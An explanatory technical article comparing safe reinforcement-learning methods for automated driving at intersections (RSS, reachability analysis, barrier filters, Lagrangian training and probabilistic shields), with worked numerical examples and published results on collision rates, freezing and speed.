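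The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may drive as if the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still far enough away, the car must brake. If the car is too close to stop, it is not responsible for the crash.

Hidden road users require further assumptions. Suppose a building blocks the ego vehicle's view of the road it is about to enter. If hidden cars drive at 15 m/s or less, the ego vehicle needs to see about 40 metres of the road. If they may drive at 30 m/s, it needs to see 135 metres, and if their speed has no limit, it can never enter. RSS therefore limits the speed that the car must allow for in hidden traffic. It also assumes that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly jump into the road, so the guarantee does not cover a child who dashes out from behind a parked van.

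### Computing every possible position

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich uses reachability analysis, which computes every position a vehicle could occupy at each future moment. If an oncoming car is driving at 15 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², it will be between 11 and 19 metres further on after one second, and between 14 and 46 metres after two.

Traffic rules make this range smaller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff combine the limit on acceleration with the assumptions that vehicles stay in the lanes open to them, don't reverse and don't exceed the speed limit by more than 20%, and that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. If the speed limit in the example is 50 km/h, the oncoming car can travel at most 33 metres in two seconds instead of 46. If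 a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the program relaxes or drops the rule for that vehicle.

The possible positions spread out so quickly that no plan can avoid them for long. A plan therefore has to end in an invariably safe state, one from which the ego vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely. Driving behind another car at a safe distance is an example, because the ego vehicle can always brake to a standstill.

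#### Checking a way out before each action

Althoff's group applied this to intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff). The learner normally chooses every 0.4 seconds whether to change lanes, which way to go at the intersection and one of seven accelerations, for a total of 63 combinations. For each combination that makes sense in the current situation, the program plans the next 0.4 seconds and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, in which the ego vehicle either brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops or accelerates out of the intersection and then brakes.

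The learner may choose a combination only if the whole trajectory, including the fail-safe manoeuvre, passes two checks. The lane check requires safe distances from vehicles in the same lane and in any lane the ego vehicle moves into. The intersection check covers conflict zones, where the ego vehicle's lane overlaps with a lane that another vehicle could take. It treats each zone as occupied from the first moment the other vehicle could reach it. If no combination passes at the next decision, the ego vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that the program has already checked. If the vehicle starts with a checked fail-safe manoeuvre, it therefore always has one available.

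This is stricter than RSS, which lets the ego vehicle rely on an oncoming driver to brake. Here the ego vehicle must clear the conflict zone before the other car could arrive, even if that car accelerates. The program also ignores traffic signs and lights, so a car that should give way blocks the zone just like one with priority.

The experiments used about 4,800 scenes from drone recordings of two four-way intersections and a T-junction in Aachen, Germany. In each scene, the ego vehicle took the place of one recorded vehicle and had to reach the same destination. The researchers set aside 30% of the scenes for testing. Each entry gives the share of test scenes in which the ego vehicle reached its goal, followed by the share in which it caused a collision:

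| Checks used | Bendplatz (four-way) | Frankenburg (four-way) | Heckstraße (T-junction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9%, 4.1% | 44.4%, 7.2% | 75.0%, 1.4% |
| Lane only | 75.8%, 1.9% | 54.6%, 4.6% | 71.2%, 2.4% |
| Intersection only | 43.3%, 4.5% | 30.4%, 4.9% | 51.7%, 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.0% | 28.8%, 0.0% |

With both checks, the ego vehicle never caused a collision, but it failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of the scenes. The lane check alone helped the learner reach its goal more often and crash less at both four-way intersections. At the T-junction the results were slightly worse, though a difference of about three collisions in 290 scenes could be chance. The intersection check caused most of the lost progress, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute to cautious parameters. They expect traffic rules to help. They left out a fourth location because the ego vehicle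 mostly stopped at the intersection there.

About 1,450 test scenes without a collision show only that the collision risk is below 0.2%, so any stronger claim depends on the proof. The researchers also removed pedestrians and cyclists, assumed a perfect view of all vehicles, and dropped scenes that started in an unsafe state. They didn't count collisions that other vehicles caused, for example by driving into the ego vehicle from behind.

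#### Crashes that don't count

Wang and Althoff show how much this last exclusion can matter. They let the ego vehicle take random actions in 2,816 scenes recorded on German highways, and their filter changed each planned trajectory to the closest safe one. The ego vehicle caused no collisions, but 11.5% of the scenes ended in a collision that the researchers attribute to another vehicle. They call their guarantee "legal safety" because it holds only if everyone else obeys traffic law.

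Some of these collisions probably wouldn't happen on a real highway, because the recorded vehicles follow their original paths and can't brake for an ego vehicle that behaves differently from the driver it replaced. But a crash matters to a passenger whoever caused it, and a requirement that counts every contact would include all of these collisions.

The filter was also slow. One check took 473 milliseconds on average, but the ego vehicle was supposed to make a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect the filter to run faster without the slower Python parts. A learner trained with the filter caused no collisions during training and learned much faster than one trained without it.

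### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h reduces the whole situation to one number, which is zero or more as long as the car is safe. For a car approaching a crosswalk, h could be the distance left over after braking to a standstill. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the condition for a car that acts in time steps: no action may reduce this safety margin too quickly. It is usually written as

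$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_k), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

where s_k is the state at step k. With η = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, which is the rule that did best in the car-following test. A positive number that loses at most a fifth of its value at each step never becomes negative, so a car that starts out safe stays safe.

If the learner's action breaks the condition, the filter searches for the closest action that satisfies it. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the crosswalk at 10 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and acts every half second. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so h is 7.5 metres. With η = 0.2, h must be at least 6 metres after the next step. The learner's action is to accelerate at 2 m/s², which would reduce h to −0.4 metres, and even holding speed would reduce it to 2.5 metres. The filter therefore brakes at 2.7 m/s², the gentlest braking that keeps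 h at 6 metres.

A larger η makes the filter intervene later. With η = 1, h only has to stay above zero, and the filter would still let the car accelerate at 1.7 m/s². The car would then have to brake almost as hard as it can from the next step on.

#### When no action satisfies the condition

The condition checks only the next step, so the guarantee depends on a good choice of h. Suppose the designer uses the distance to the crosswalk as h, with η = 0.5. A car at 10 m/s covers 5 metres per step, and the filter lets it go from 20 metres to 15, then to 10 and then to 5. At the next step, the distance must be at least 2.5 metres, but even full braking leaves only 0.5 metres. No action now meets the condition, and the car can't stop before the crosswalk, even though every earlier action passed the filter.

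The main weakness of existing barrier filters, according to *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), is that cars in dense traffic get close to each other so quickly that no available braking or steering satisfies the barrier condition. Their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and uses the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre as the barrier function h. As long as h is not negative, the vehicles can still brake safely. In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented all collisions of unsafe learned policies. In recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than that of the human drivers.

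The proof covers only vehicles that cooperate. Each one has to broadcast its position, speed and route without delay and do its share of avoiding a collision, which the filter divides between the two vehicles involved. A human driver at a left turn does neither, so the proof doesn't apply.

Many designers derive a barrier filter's condition for continuous time but run the filter in steps. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) warns that the controls may then switch rapidly back and forth or the car may leave the safe set. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), a barrier filter's safe set is generally smaller than the largest possible one, so the filter blocks some safe actions. A strict enough filter can stop traffic completely. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), a related filter eliminated all collisions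 at a simulated four-way intersection but also intervened when no collision would have happened.

Wang and Althoff also tested an earlier barrier filter for highways, which assumed that the cars ahead would brake as hard as possible in their own lanes. This worst case does not include a car that changes lanes. With this filter, the ego vehicle had more unsafe runs as it planned further ahead, whereas their own method had none at any planning length.

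### Masking, replacing or projecting

These filters differ in how they prevent unsafe actions. In the crosswalk example with η = 0.2, the safe action set contains every acceleration from −4 to −2.7 m/s², and the learner would otherwise accelerate at 2 m/s². Masking lets the learner choose only from the safe action set, as in the shield of Bouton and colleagues and the experiments in Aachen. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the original, such as braking at 4 m/s² or a random choice from the set. Projection substitutes the closest safe action, here −2.7 m/s².

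The choice between projection, replacement and masking affects what the learner experiences, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Projection moves every unsafe choice to the edge of the safe set, so the learner tries the actions there far too often. Staying at the edge also tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Replacing unsafe choices with the same fail-safe action gives the learner too much experience of that action, whereas random replacements spread it over the whole safe set. Masking doesn't distort exploration, but the program must find most of the safe actions before the learner chooses. This is easy with four possible accelerations and much harder with continuous steering and braking.

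The researchers compared the three approaches on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone, using five learning algorithms. None of the filtered learners violated the safety requirement. On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small rounding errors left the optimization without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Neither problem involves traffic, so the ranking may differ at an intersection.

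They also compared ways of recording an action that the filter had changed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action taken, which improved projection but made replacement worse. Some algorithms are designed to train only on data from the current policy, and a replacement can be an action that this policy would rarely choose. The best results came from crediting the learner's original action and subtracting a small penalty whenever the filter intervened. The learner then proposed fewer unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues caution that such a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks. At a left turn, a learner could avoid the penalty by never leaving the stop line.

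*FAITH* (2026) reports lower returns in simulations without traffic when the learner trained without the filter's corrections. Brorholt and colleagues report a similar result for their shield.

### Comparing worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

If its assumptions hold, a worst-case guarantee is stronger than any probabilistic one. Each approved action then has zero risk, so the risk doesn't add up over 60 steps, eight other cars or 2 million turns a week. Nor can a car take less risk now in order to take more later. The designer needs only an upper limit on how hard drivers can brake, which is much easier to find than how often they brake.

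When its assumptions fail, the guarantee does not limit the risk at all, even though the proof remains correct. Suppose the ego vehicle turns left in front of a car that is 45 metres away, as RSS allows, and one oncoming driver in 2,000 is looking at a phone and doesn't brake. If each of these cases ends in a crash, the risk is 0.0005 per turn, five times the limit of 0.0001. A probabilistic shield whose model included distracted drivers would block the turn.

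Some uncertainty has no limit. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that only probabilistic guarantees are possible if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. The random velocities of the pedestrians in Cano Córdoba's parking lot, for example, followed a bell curve, so any speed was possible. Similarly, a filter can allow for a sensor's position error of up to half a metre, but if the detector sometimes misses a pedestrian completely, the filter would have to treat every spot as possibly occupied.

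A worst-case guarantee can still support a probabilistic requirement. If all its assumptions hold throughout a turn with probability 0.9999, the chance of a collision is at most 0.0001. It may be much lower, since most drivers who break a rule don't hit anyone. Showing that the assumptions hold this often takes about 30,000 turns without a violation, by the rule of three. Researchers can look for violations in recordings of ordinary traffic before the automated car drives there, although people may behave differently once it does.

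## Methods that need no traffic model

Probabilistic shields need transition probabilities, and worst-case filters need limits on what other road users will do. A learner needs neither if it records the consequences of its actions and learns from them which actions are dangerous. Learning about collisions this way means having them during training, so training takes place in a simulator. The car therefore learns what is safe in the simulator's traffic, which developers still have to program.

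### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP combines the expected return J_R and the expected cost J_C, which must not exceed a limit d, into one number, the Lagrangian:

$$L = J_R - m\,(J_C - d)$$

The factor m is the Lagrange multiplier. While m stays fixed, increasing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of m for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts the penalty by a step of size α:

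$$m \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; m + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

The penalty rises while the policy costs too much and falls once the cost is below the limit.

In the earlier example with wide and narrow gaps, let a collision cost 1 and let d be 0.0001. At m = 0, the car goes in any gap and crashes in 0.7% of its turns, so m rises. Once m passes about 2.3, the penalty calculated earlier, the car waits for a wide gap and the risk drops to 0.00005. That is below the limit, so m falls until the car goes back to using narrow gaps. It takes 138 rounds of safe driving to undo the rise in m from one risky round. If the learner always finds the best policy immediately, training settles into a cycle of about 139 rounds, in one of which the car takes 70 times the permitted risk. The average risk over the cycle meets the limit exactly, but the finished policy depends on when training stops.

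Real training runs also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the multiplier reacts late because it adds up past errors. They dampened the oscillation by adding terms for the current violation and for how quickly the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes both update rules and reports less oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognized problem, even with a single multiplier.

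Rare collisions also make the update unreliable, because the program has to estimate J_C from a limited number of runs. If the permitted risk is 0.0001 per turn, a policy with a risk of 0.001 still has a 37% chance of completing a batch of 1,000 turns without a collision. When that happens, the multiplier falls even though the policy exceeds the permitted risk.

### When a cost limit is a risk limit

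With a cost of 1 per collision, the expected cost equals the collision probability only if the program counts each collision once and doesn't discount later costs.

Counting every unsafe step as a violation makes the limit stricter than intended. If a car blocks the crosswalk for 10 steps, that counts as 10 violations, so a limit of 0.0001 violations per run allows this in only one run in 100,000. Policies within the limit still meet the required probability, but the limit also rules out others that would meet it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

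Discounting makes the limit looser. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision. If all collisions happened then, a limit of 0.0001 on the discounted cost would permit a risk of 0.00027. The effect is larger in simulators that run at 20 steps per second, where a collision after 15 seconds counts as 0.05 and the limit permits about 20 times the intended risk. The learner can also reduce its discounted cost by delaying a collision without preventing it.

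Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a correction that amounts to multiplying the limit by γᵀ, where T is the number of the run's last step. For T = 100, the limit becomes 0.000037. This keeps the collision probability at or below 0.0001 no matter when collisions happen, but it is stricter than necessary for early ones. The researchers also tried giving each run a cost based on whether the whole run was safe, which would match the requirement exactly. Learning tended to stall, possibly because this signal is so sparse, so they used a cost for each step instead.

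Mestres and colleagues' algorithm has no multiplier. At each update, it considers the changes to the network that should keep the cost within its limit or bring it back there, and picks the one closest to the change that would raise the reward fastest. They prove that, with high probability, any excess over the limit stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and a sampling error. For costs between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.0001 and 95% confidence, one of the proof's two conditions requires almost 900 million runs per update. They acknowledge that their experiments, with a humanoid robot and a small drone, used fewer runs than the proof requires.

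### A cyclist, a tailgater and a car alongside

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lagrangian training to a CARLA intersection with traffic lights. The ego vehicle must turn left, turn right or go straight. When it comes within 25 metres of a cyclist who is about to run a red light, the cyclist rushes across with probability 0.4 and yields with probability 0.3. Otherwise the cyclist slows down, pauses, then speeds up. Another car follows 1 metre behind the ego vehicle, and a third drives alongside and may change lanes.

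Braking for the cyclist can cause a rear-end collision, and swerving can cause a collision with the car alongside. Each hazard has its own costs and multipliers. The researchers first trained a policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds multipliers to PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. The changes to the network that would reduce one cost often partly cancelled out those that would reduce another.

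Their method, BAP-SRL, gives each cost k a weight between 0 and 1 at every recorded step:

$$w_k = \sigma\bigl(\ln m_k + \rho_k + 3\,\Delta_k\bigr)$$

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier m_k reflects how hard the limit has been to meet so far, and Δ_k is mainly an estimate of how much more cost the action will cause than the policy's usual behaviour. The designer sets the priority ρ_k, which is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If m_k is 1 and Δ_k is 0, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12, so avoiding the cyclist counts about four times as much as avoiding the car behind. The program uses these weights only in training.

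| Method | All collisions | Cyclist | Car behind | Car alongside | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 14.7 s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 17.9 s |
| PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO variant | 16.5% | 9% | 1% | 6.5% | 16.7 s |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 16.9 s |

PPO's high collision rate is less surprising given its reward, which includes 100 points for arriving and −100 for a collision. A policy that crashes in 44% of its runs and arrives in the rest still averages 12 points per run from these two terms.

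With about 100 test runs per method, the drop in collision rate from 23% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between BAP-SRL and the CRPO variant, which combines the constraints in another way, could be. Much of the gain depends on the priorities chosen by hand. When Lian and colleagues gave all three hazards the same priority, the collision rate doubled to 18%. At left turns, BAP-SRL succeeded in 91.7% of runs and plain PPO-Lagrangian in 92.3%, so the improvement came from right turns and driving straight.

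BAP-SRL also far exceeded its own cost limit. The paper lists a cost of 50 per collision and a limit of 0.1 for each hazard, which allows a collision rate of 0.2% per hazard. The measured rates were 2%, 3% and 4%. At the permitted rates, 100 runs would contain an average of 0.6 collisions across the three hazards, but there were nine.

Discounting explains at most part of the gap. The paper defines the limit with discounted costs, although its multiplier update uses the expected cost of an episode. If costs were discounted by 0.99 per step, a collision after 10 seconds would count as 0.13, and the limit would allow a collision rate of about 1.5% per hazard. Training may also have been too short. Its 4 million steps, in rounds of 200,000, allowed only 20 updates of the multipliers. At a collision rate of 4%, an update still raises the multiplier by 0.07, so the penalty had probably not reached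 its final level.

A collision rate of 9% is 900 times the limit of 0.0001, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because every run included all three hazards. On the other hand, the simulator gave the ego vehicle exact positions, which makes the task easier than real driving.

### Rules that reweight the policy

A learner can also use general rules about danger without a full model of traffic. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". A neural network estimates from sensor data how likely it is that an obstacle is there. Together they give P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield multiplies the policy's probability π of each action by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

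$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

In a simplified version of the paper's example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating when there is one causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and braking is always safe. If the original policy accelerates half the time, the shielded policy does so 22% of the time. But if the original policy accelerates 99% of the time, the shielded policy still does so 96.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes a policy less safe according to the shield's rules, but it doesn't guarantee any upper limit on the remaining risk. They therefore also penalize unsafe policies during training, with a weight that the designer has to choose.

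The basic version looks only one step ahead. In a racing game, the sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's momentum. A shield that rejected unsafe actions led to 18% more violations than no shield, while reweighting halved them. Looking further ahead quickly becomes too slow. In Pac-Man, extending the rules from one step to four increased the time for one evaluation from 0.01 to 27 seconds.

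Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this drawback by having the program learn the safety of a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection. The program starts with a guess and, after each step, corrects it towards the probability that the step was safe multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the manoeuvre. The shield then reweights manoeuvres instead of single actions.

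They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours and a military zone is always off limits. On the larger map, the learner committed 83% fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian learner. With an estimate trained in advance, violations were close to zero, though that estimate needs its own driving data. On a smaller map, where the agent was forced to repeat its previous action in 30% of steps, the reduction was 80% without training the estimate in advance.

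The Lagrangian learner was hard to tune. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of cost limit and step size on the larger map. With the setting they chose, the agent reached the goal but committed 773 violations. Some settings with a larger step size led to little more than 200 violations, but the agent never reached the goal. The comparison therefore uses the safest Lagrangian setting that solved the task. The researchers assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and suggested CARLA as a next test.

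Option shielding accounts for small risks that add up, but reweighting does little to reduce them. Suppose the policy is equally likely to wait, which is completely safe, or to make the earlier turn, whose 60 small risks add up to about 0.006. After reweighting, it still chooses the turn 49.8% of the time, although the turn carries 60 times the permitted risk.

### Risk budgets without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the risk budgets described earlier to learning without a model. The method, ProSh, learns a backup critic, a network Q_b(s, a) that estimates the lowest achievable cost after each action. The policy chooses actions and assigns a budget to each. If the average budget is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the car has a budget of 0.0001, and the policy chooses an action with a risk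 of 0.0003 when waiting carries no risk, the shield allows the action with probability 1/3 and otherwise makes the car wait.

The earlier method let the learner divide the budget among the possible next states, which requires a list of those states and their probabilities. ProSh uses a fixed rule instead. Without discounting, if the chosen action has budget y and leads to state s′, the new budget is

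$$q' = y - Q_b(s,a) + \min_{a'} Q_b(s',a')$$

Every possible next state therefore receives its own lowest achievable cost plus the same surplus. In the earlier left-turn example, where the learner meets either an oncoming car or a pedestrian, it can't reserve its whole budget for going ahead of the car. It can go half the time in either case, which has the same overall risk but may earn less reward. This is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh can find the best safe policy only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome, unlike in traffic.

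Their safety bound does cover random outcomes. If the starting budget q₀ is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$q_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The experiments used a cost discount factor of 0.995, which makes the second term 400Δ. To keep that term below 0.0001, the critic must be accurate to within 0.00000025 everywhere. By the rule of three, showing that the risk of one action in one state is that low takes 12 million trials without a collision. Random exploration adds another term, and the bound still applies to discounted cost, so it undercounts late collisions.

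The error Δ shrinks to zero if the program keeps a table and tries every action in every state often enough. Under stricter assumptions, it also does so for some neural networks. The bound is therefore weakest early in training, when the critic has had little data. Cost critics also tend to underestimate, and ProSh uses a modified training target to counter this. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes another correction that brought the measured bias close to zero. But the theorem depends on the worst error, and a critic with no bias on average can still give a badly wrong estimate when a child steps out from behind a van.

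ProSh stayed within its cost limits in six simulated tasks with running robots and small vehicles, apart from occasional small violations. Several Lagrangian and other constrained learners exceeded the limits much more often. None of the tasks involved traffic. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1 and the limit was 5 or 10 per run, so a policy could take several unsafe steps in every run and still stay within the limit.

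## What the guarantee costs in speed and progress

Restricting a learner's actions usually makes the car slower, and a strict enough restriction keeps it from crossing at all. The collision rate doesn't measure either effect, so a designer should report it together with the time to goal, the frozen rate, shield interventions and harsh braking.

### Measures that belong together

The frozen rate is the share of runs in which the car makes too little progress and times out. Real cars get stuck too. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection and eventually called the police. The incident shows that a frozen car can affect people other than its passengers, but not how often this happens or whether a safety system caused it.

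The average time to goal is misleading without the frozen rate, the share of runs that time out. Suppose car A crosses in 20 seconds in every run. Car B crosses in 12 seconds when the road is empty, which is half the time, and otherwise times out after 60 seconds. B looks faster if the average includes only the runs that reach the goal, but it averages 36 seconds if each timeout counts as 60.

An intervention by the safety filter is unnecessary if the car would have been safe without it. In a simulator, the designer can check this by repeating the run with the filter switched off. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* describes 100 test cases at a four-way intersection. Without the filter, the controller had collisions in 4 cases when there were three vehicles, 12 when there were four and 15 when there were five, so any intervention in the other cases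 prevented no collision.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters for a camera-guided robot by counting the safe actions each one blocks. It compares them at the same error level because any filter can block fewer safe actions by allowing more unsafe ones. At an error level of 0.02, one filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two.

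Harsh braking needs to be measured separately because a shield can prevent collisions by braking late and hard, which passengers feel and which may leave a car following closely unable to stop in time. Cano Córdoba measured jerk and use of the brake pedal in the parking lot, but for their left turns Bouton and colleagues reported only collisions and time taken.

### Speed against safety

Bouton and colleagues trained a series of policies with different rewards, varying the collision penalty from 1 to 5 and the penalty for each action from 0 to 0.05. They plotted each policy's collision rate against its average time to goal. The best policies form a Pareto frontier, meaning no other policy in the series is both safer and faster. In the scenario with a car and a pedestrian, shielded learning reached combinations of speed and safety that ordinary learning did not reach with any of these rewards.

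The curves show the policies that training found, which may not be the best an unshielded learner could achieve. But finding equally good policies by tuning the reward takes a lot of computation, since each new pair of weights requires another million-step training run.

In the earlier test results of Bouton and colleagues, the shield added an average of about 660 steps for each collision it prevented in the scenario with a car and a pedestrian, and about 3,800 in the scenario with only a car. If a step lasts half a second, these delays are about 5 and 32 minutes. Under the reward used by Isele and colleagues, which treats a crash as equivalent to 220 seconds of delay, the unshielded policy would score higher in both scenarios.

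The earlier example with wide and narrow gaps shows how the threshold itself affects speed:

| Safety threshold λ | Gaps the car may use | Average wait (steps) | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.99 | Both | 0 | 0.007 |
| From 0.99 to just below 0.99995 | Wide only | 2.3 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99995 or higher | None, so the fallback decides | – | – |

In this example, relaxing the threshold from 0.9999 to 0.999 permits ten times the risk but saves no time, because the car still has to wait for a wide gap. A real intersection has many kinds of gaps, so the waiting time changes in smaller jumps, but a designer who tests only two thresholds could still miss them.

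#### Why a constraint can speed up learning

Without a shield, a learner must learn from rare collisions which actions are dangerous, and early in training it may crash before it ever receives the reward for arriving. A shield avoids both problems. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) describes learning from rare, large collision penalties as slow and often leading to overly cautious driving.

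Bouton and colleagues' shielded learner only kept pace with the unshielded one. The benefit is clearer in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent crosses a slippery floor next to lava. With a shield at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training. Ascari and colleagues also report that their shielded learner quickly found an optimal policy.

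A changing shield can interrupt this progress. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has to adapt its policy after the shield changes, and its reward takes time to recover.

### A filter that loosens when the policy is confident

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies freezing at a simulated four-lane intersection without traffic lights. Its system, RUDC, combines a risk-averse learner with a barrier filter whose strictness depends on the policy's uncertainty.

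The learner predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action and chooses the action with the highest average over its worst 25% of returns, called the CVaR. Suppose going earns 50 points in 90% of cases and ends in a crash that loses 50 points in the other 10%, while waiting always earns 35. Going has the higher overall average, at 40 points, but its worst 25% of cases average 10 because two fifths of them are crashes, so the learner waits.

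Five networks make these predictions, each trained on a different random selection of the data. RUDC calculates the policy's uncertainty as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

σ_e measures how much the five networks disagree about the average of the worst quarter of returns, and σ_a measures how much returns vary within that quarter. Disagreement tends to be high in unfamiliar situations, and variation is high where traffic is hard to predict.

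The filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's acceleration and steering that satisfies its barrier condition. The safety margin h is the squared distance to another vehicle minus the squared distance required. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, and a small network corrects its predictions of h. Leaving out that correction, the condition is

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_k) - \delta(\sigma)$$

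With δ = 0, this is the ordinary barrier condition, which limits how quickly the margin may shrink. A positive δ loosens that limit. In RUDC, δ is positive whenever the uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, so the filter is looser than the ordinary one in about 95% of situations and stricter in the rest. Above the 97.5th percentile, the filter tightens twice as fast.

Li and colleagues tested the policies with random destinations and 20 vehicles per kilometre, and on left turns with 30 vehicles per kilometre, which is denser than the training traffic. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules that ends the run. Speeds are in m/s:

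| Policy | Random: frozen | Random: violations | Random: speed | Dense left: frozen | Dense left: violations | Dense left: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 | 3.3% | 35.3% | 8.7 |
| Switch to a backup policy at high risk | 42.0% | 15.0% | 6.5 | 47.3% | 15.8% | 5.4 |
| RUDC without its filter | 0.1% | 10.1% | 7.8 | 1.2% | 15.5% | 7.5 |
| Strict filter | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.8 | 88.1% | 3.4% | 3.2 |
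| Full RUDC | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.3 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.7 |

With random destinations, the strict filter made the car freeze in most runs without making it safer than full RUDC. Results were similar with a second barrier formula. The car froze in 82.4% of runs with the strict filter and 2.9% with the adaptive one, and the violation rates were 8.7% and 5.8%.

Much of RUDC's improvement came from changes to the learner. With random destinations, using an ensemble reduced violations from 21.1% to 15.2%, risk-averse training reduced them to 10.1%, and the adaptive filter reduced them to 4.5%. That is 450 times the 0.01% limit used by Bouton and colleagues, although the simulators differ and the 4.5% includes breaches of traffic rules.

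In dense left turns, the car had less than half as many violations per run with the strict filter as with RUDC, but it completed only 8.5% of its turns, compared with 86.3% with RUDC. If a frozen car kept trying until it completed the turn or had a violation, and each attempt had the same chances, 29% of turns would end in a violation with the strict filter and 8% with RUDC. The strict filter's lower rate per run is an advantage only if someone can safely take over a frozen car.

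Cars could freeze after passing the stop line. With random destinations, the car using the strict filter covered 78.5% of its route on average, so failed runs must have covered about three quarters of theirs. During one left turn in dense traffic, the car swerved right and ended up in a standoff with other vehicles.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The strict filter was also active during training, when the car hardly moved and gained little experience of crossing. The freezing may therefore come partly from a poorly trained policy. Applying the strict filter to the finished RUDC policy would separate this cause from the filter's direct effect, but Li and colleagues do not report this test.

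They also don't compare RUDC with a fixed filter of medium strictness. For one of the two barrier formulas, they chose the settings with the fewest violations, a criterion that can favour a car that hardly moves. Because RUDC loosens its filter most of the time, a constant amount of loosening might work just as well. In Zhou and colleagues' car-following tests, a larger fixed margin did slightly better than an adaptive one.

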